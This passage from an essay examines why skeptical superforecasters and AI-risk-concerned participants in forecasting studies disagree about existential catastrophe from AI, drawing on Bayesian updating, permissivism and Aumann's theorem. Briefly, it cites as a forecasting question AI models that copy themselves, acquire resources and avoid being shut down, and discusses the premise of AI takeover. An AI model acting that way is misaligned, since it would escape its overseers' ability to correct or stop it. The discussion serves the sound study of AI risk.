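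He admits that the rule has a drawback. The few people who take strange arguments seriously are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but they are also the only ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed in 1939 that splitting uranium atoms released more neutrons than it used up. He concluded that a chain reaction could cause an explosion of unprecedented power. No bomb had ever worked this way, so a forecaster who ignored theory would have dismissed the idea. But Rotblat had measurements to support his argument, and the skeptics found that the case about AI lacked them.

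### Who has to argue from theory?

The two sides may appear to use different methods only because they are defending different conclusions. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2023 study suggested that the concerned participants' reliance on theory was a "structural side effect" of their position. Nobody has ever developed AGI, very deadly technology has never been cheap and easy to copy, and no supply chain has been automated enough to sustain itself. A skeptic can simply point to this record, but anyone who expects the future to be different needs a theory to explain why.

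A superforecaster who took part in the XPT thought this was probably right but didn't think it helped the concerned side. The superforecaster argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when no other kind of argument is available, and that a forecaster gets no extra credit for defending a difficult position. If careful people spend many hours on an argument and remain unconvinced, it probably isn't one of the exceptions. The superforecaster also thought the concerned side had more reason to be biased, because its members may be among the most important people in history if they are right, while the superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%.

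Another commenter replied that the superforecasters had earned their reputation on geopolitical questions lasting a few months, and that several concerned participants had records at least as good on such questions. Others objected that FRI had chosen these superforecasters for their skepticism, so failing to persuade them was weaker evidence than failing to persuade a random group. The first commenter answered that nobody had selected the superforecasters in the XPT for skepticism, and they hadn't changed their estimates much either.

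The debate about AI progress can help test the structural explanation, because there the recent record favored the concerned side. Concerned participants extended the trends in computing power and efficiency, while some skeptics expected those trends to fall short on theoretical grounds. One skeptic argued that language models only match patterns, and that a system with real agency would need new concepts, including an understanding of causation. This suggests that how people on both sides argue depends partly on which side the record favors.

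Someone can reject the long case for AI risk and still take a short version seriously. The superforecaster who warned against long arguments was most moved by the argument that if people create a new class of agents more powerful than themselves, those agents could end up in control. The superforecaster called this a kind of base-rate argument, drawn from the history of colonialism and empire, but considered the analogy weak because people will get to design the agents.

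### Do people distrust theory on other subjects?

If the two sides use different methods, the difference should show up on subjects other than AI. One reader objected to calling trust in theory a difference in worldview before anyone had checked this. The concerned participants are at least consistent if they reason from theory about most questions, even if they are wrong, but doing so only for AI could be special pleading for an idea they are attached to.

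Nobody has yet tested whether the difference is one of belief or of method. A researcher could give both groups past theoretical arguments that predicted some great change, with the names and dates removed, and ask how likely each prediction was to come true. The set should include successes like Rotblat's as well as failures. People who distrust theory in general would give low probabilities throughout. The results would also show which group was better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

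The evidence so far is only suggestive. One skeptic in the study had concluded from discussing many thought experiments at college that people should be highly skeptical of them, a view that wasn't specific to AI. The XPT participants who worried more about AI also worried more about nuclear and biological risks. This could be because they trusted theory more or because they were more inclined to expect disasters of any kind.

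### What would change people's minds?

People who use the same method to weigh evidence can still move further apart when they learn a new fact, at least in percentage points. Suppose both sides agree that some discovery multiplies the odds of a catastrophe by ten. A skeptic at 0.12% goes to about 1.2%, and a concerned participant at 20% goes to about 71%. The gap between them grows from about 20 points to 70.

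FRI looked for questions whose answers would reduce the disagreement. The best one it found was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If the answer was yes, the median skeptic's estimate of existential risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

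This fits a difference in either method or belief. The skeptics gave little weight to theories about such behavior but would respond to a demonstration, which seems to strongly support a difference in method. But the median skeptic thought there was only a 1% chance that the answer would be yes, compared with 25% for the median concerned participant. People who find a result more surprising should learn more from it, even if everyone follows the same rules.

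Expecting one's estimate to change little isn't a sign of stubbornness. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't, without being inconsistent, also think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later raise it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

The participants disagreed about how to interpret evidence, but not always along group lines. FRI asked how their estimates of AI risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Of the 22 participants, ten said it would raise their estimate (five skeptics and five concerned participants), eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign of dangerous AI to come. If each group had its own method, you would expect more agreement within the groups.

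The groups differed more clearly about whose change of mind would matter, since each expected to learn more from its own peers. One skeptic gave little weight to alignment researchers becoming less worried because "they seem to think very differently to me". The skeptic distrusted how the researchers reason, and more facts about AI may not change that. But the skeptic added that their own response would depend on why the researchers had changed their minds.

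Participants were also poor at predicting what would change their minds. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, yet several lowered them when governments began paying more attention to AI in the spring of 2023. FRI asked twice about a scenario in which AI systems killed growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on the question, their answers placed the scenario among those that would raise their estimates most. When they spent about an hour, the median participant said it would lower the estimate, and individual answers ranged from a 6% to a 90% risk of catastrophe.

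### Longer horizons and shared premises

The skeptics gave a 30% chance to the broader set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, close to the concerned group's 40%. If the skeptics' disagreement came from a distrust of theory, we would expect a wider gap, because a person who distrusts theory should distrust it for the distant future too.

The trust formula shows that distrust alone cannot easily explain this. If the theoretical argument implies a 40% chance of these outcomes over a thousand years, and someone who ignored it would say 1%, then an estimate of 30% requires about 74% trust in the argument. That is more than 900 times the trust that the formula required for existential catastrophe by 2100. The broader outcomes include a halving of the population, and skeptics may have based part of their 30% on the history of wars and plagues. Even so, people who thought theories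 about AI were worthless would be very unlikely to give such a high estimate. The skeptics' low figures for this century seem to come more from a belief that change is slow and extinction difficult than from distrust of theory.

Superforecasters' ratings of Carlsmith's six premises also suggest that the difference is one of belief. They rated the first three premises higher than he did and disagreed with him most about takeover. If they had been discounting the argument because of its form, they would probably have rated all six low.

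A difference in method could still explain disagreement about the takeover premise. By 2023, forecasters could judge timelines and incentives by looking at existing AI systems and investment, but nobody had seen an AI system take power. A forecaster who demands evidence before believing a theory would accept the premises about timelines and incentives but doubt the one about takeover. So would a forecaster who had thought about takeovers and found them unlikely. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could ask the superforecasters how they would rate the takeover premise if they fully trusted the reasoning behind it.

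### Can one body of evidence support two estimates?

Skeptics and concerned participants may have different standards of evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether this would mean that one side is making a mistake. Supporters of *uniqueness* hold that a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude toward any claim, so two people with the same evidence can't rationally give different probabilities. Supporters of *permissivism* think they sometimes can.

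Roger White is the best-known defender of uniqueness. Tokhadze (2022) explains in *Extreme Permissivism Revisited* that White's argument relies on evidential support being objective, meaning that if some evidence makes a belief rational for one person, it makes that belief rational for everyone. White also imagined a pill that gives you one of two opposite beliefs at random. He asked why, if you know that the evidence permits either belief, examining the evidence is a better way to reach the truth than taking the pill.

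Thomas Kelly argues that permissivism should be the default view because uniqueness is such a strong claim that a single case in which the evidence allows two rational answers would refute it. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* tries to answer this argument. Kelly also drew on William James's observation that people forming beliefs aim both to gain truths and to avoid errors, and can reasonably weigh these aims differently. A concerned participant might be more afraid of missing a real danger, and a skeptic more afraid of believing a false alarm.

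James's point applies better to belief than to probability. Someone who fears false alarms might refuse to believe a claim until it is 95% likely, but that fear gives them no reason to report 0.12% if they think the chance is 20%. Fear of error may explain why two people act differently on the same estimate, but not why their estimates differ by a factor of more than 160.

Tokhadze distinguishes a mild permissivism, which allows rational people to hold different probabilities, from an extreme one, which allows one of them to believe a claim and the other to disbelieve it. The mild version is very popular among philosophers who study knowledge. The dispute about AI could count as mild, because both 0.12% and 20% are well below 50%. Asked for a yes or no, the typical member of each group would say that AI won't cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. But mild permissivism is much easier to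 accept when the estimates are 60% and 65%, and a government would respond very differently to 0.12% and 20%.

*A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* also challenges permissivists to explain why some evidence leaves room for disagreement and other evidence doesn't. A permissivist could say that the asteroid record forced superforecasters and experts in the XPT to nearly the same answer, while the evidence about AI is too limited to do so. This explanation is sensible, but it implies that the evidence did little to produce either group's AI estimate, which makes both estimates look fragile.

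Permissivism may not show that both sides are rational. Walker (2022) reaches that conclusion about many disputes among philosophers in *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement*. Evidence can permit more than one estimate without permitting the two that people actually hold. For example, the reasonable estimates of AI catastrophe might range from 1% to 10%, which would exclude those of both the median skeptic and the median concerned participant.

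Even if both estimates are rational, people still have to decide what to do when they learn that an equally well-informed and reliable person disagrees. Philosophers divide on this too, as Jackson and LaFore describe. David Christensen thinks that you should become less confident, because refusing to do so seems dogmatic, while Kelly has argued that you may keep your view. If the median skeptic and the median concerned participant met halfway, they would settle on 10% using the ordinary average of their estimates, or 1.5% using the geometric average. Few participants seem to have felt any need to compromise, perhaps because they didn't consider each other equally reliable about AI.

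### Why informed people failed to agree

The economist Robert Aumann proved a theorem in 1976 that helps identify why the two sides continued to disagree. As Bostrom and colleagues state it, rational Bayesians must assign the same probability to a claim if they have identical priors and *common knowledge* of each other's estimates and rationality. Common knowledge means that each knows these things, knows that the other knows them, and so on. They don't have to share their evidence, because each can learn enough from the other's estimate.

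Suppose two inspectors both think there is a 1% chance that an AI system is dangerous. Each privately runs a test that gives a warning for 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. The tests are independent. The first inspector gets a warning and raises the estimate to 8.3%. The second gets no warning and lowers it to 0.11%. When they announce these figures, each can work out what the other's test showed. The two results cancel out, and both inspectors return to 1%.

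If the first inspector had started at 20% instead of 1%, the warning would have raised the estimate to 69%. Once the inspectors share their starting points and results, the first goes back to 20% and the second to 1%. Both have moved a long way, and the disagreement that remains comes from their priors, so it is a difference in belief. If they both start from 1% but each thinks the other can't run a test properly, they stay at 8.3% and 0.11%. They disagree then because they don't trust each other's reasoning, which is closer to a difference in method.

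In the 2023 study, participants discussed their forecasts and reasons on a shared platform for two months, so they had a good idea of each other's estimates. Private information can't explain the lasting disagreement on its own, because the theorem already allows for it. The theorem's remaining assumptions are that people have identical priors and trust each other's reasoning. Bostrom and colleagues consider identical priors the most doubtful assumption in real disputes. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the groups started from different priors and that neither trusted the other's reasoning enough to change its estimates much, so both assumptions failed.

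People with different priors should still change their estimates when they learn what others think, while people who distrust each other should not, so how far the two groups moved could indicate whether priors or distrust mattered more. In the 2023 study they barely moved toward each other, which looks like distrust. But the skeptics had already spent months in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), where they learned that AI experts were more worried than they were. They may have made whatever adjustment they thought this deserved before the 2023 study began.
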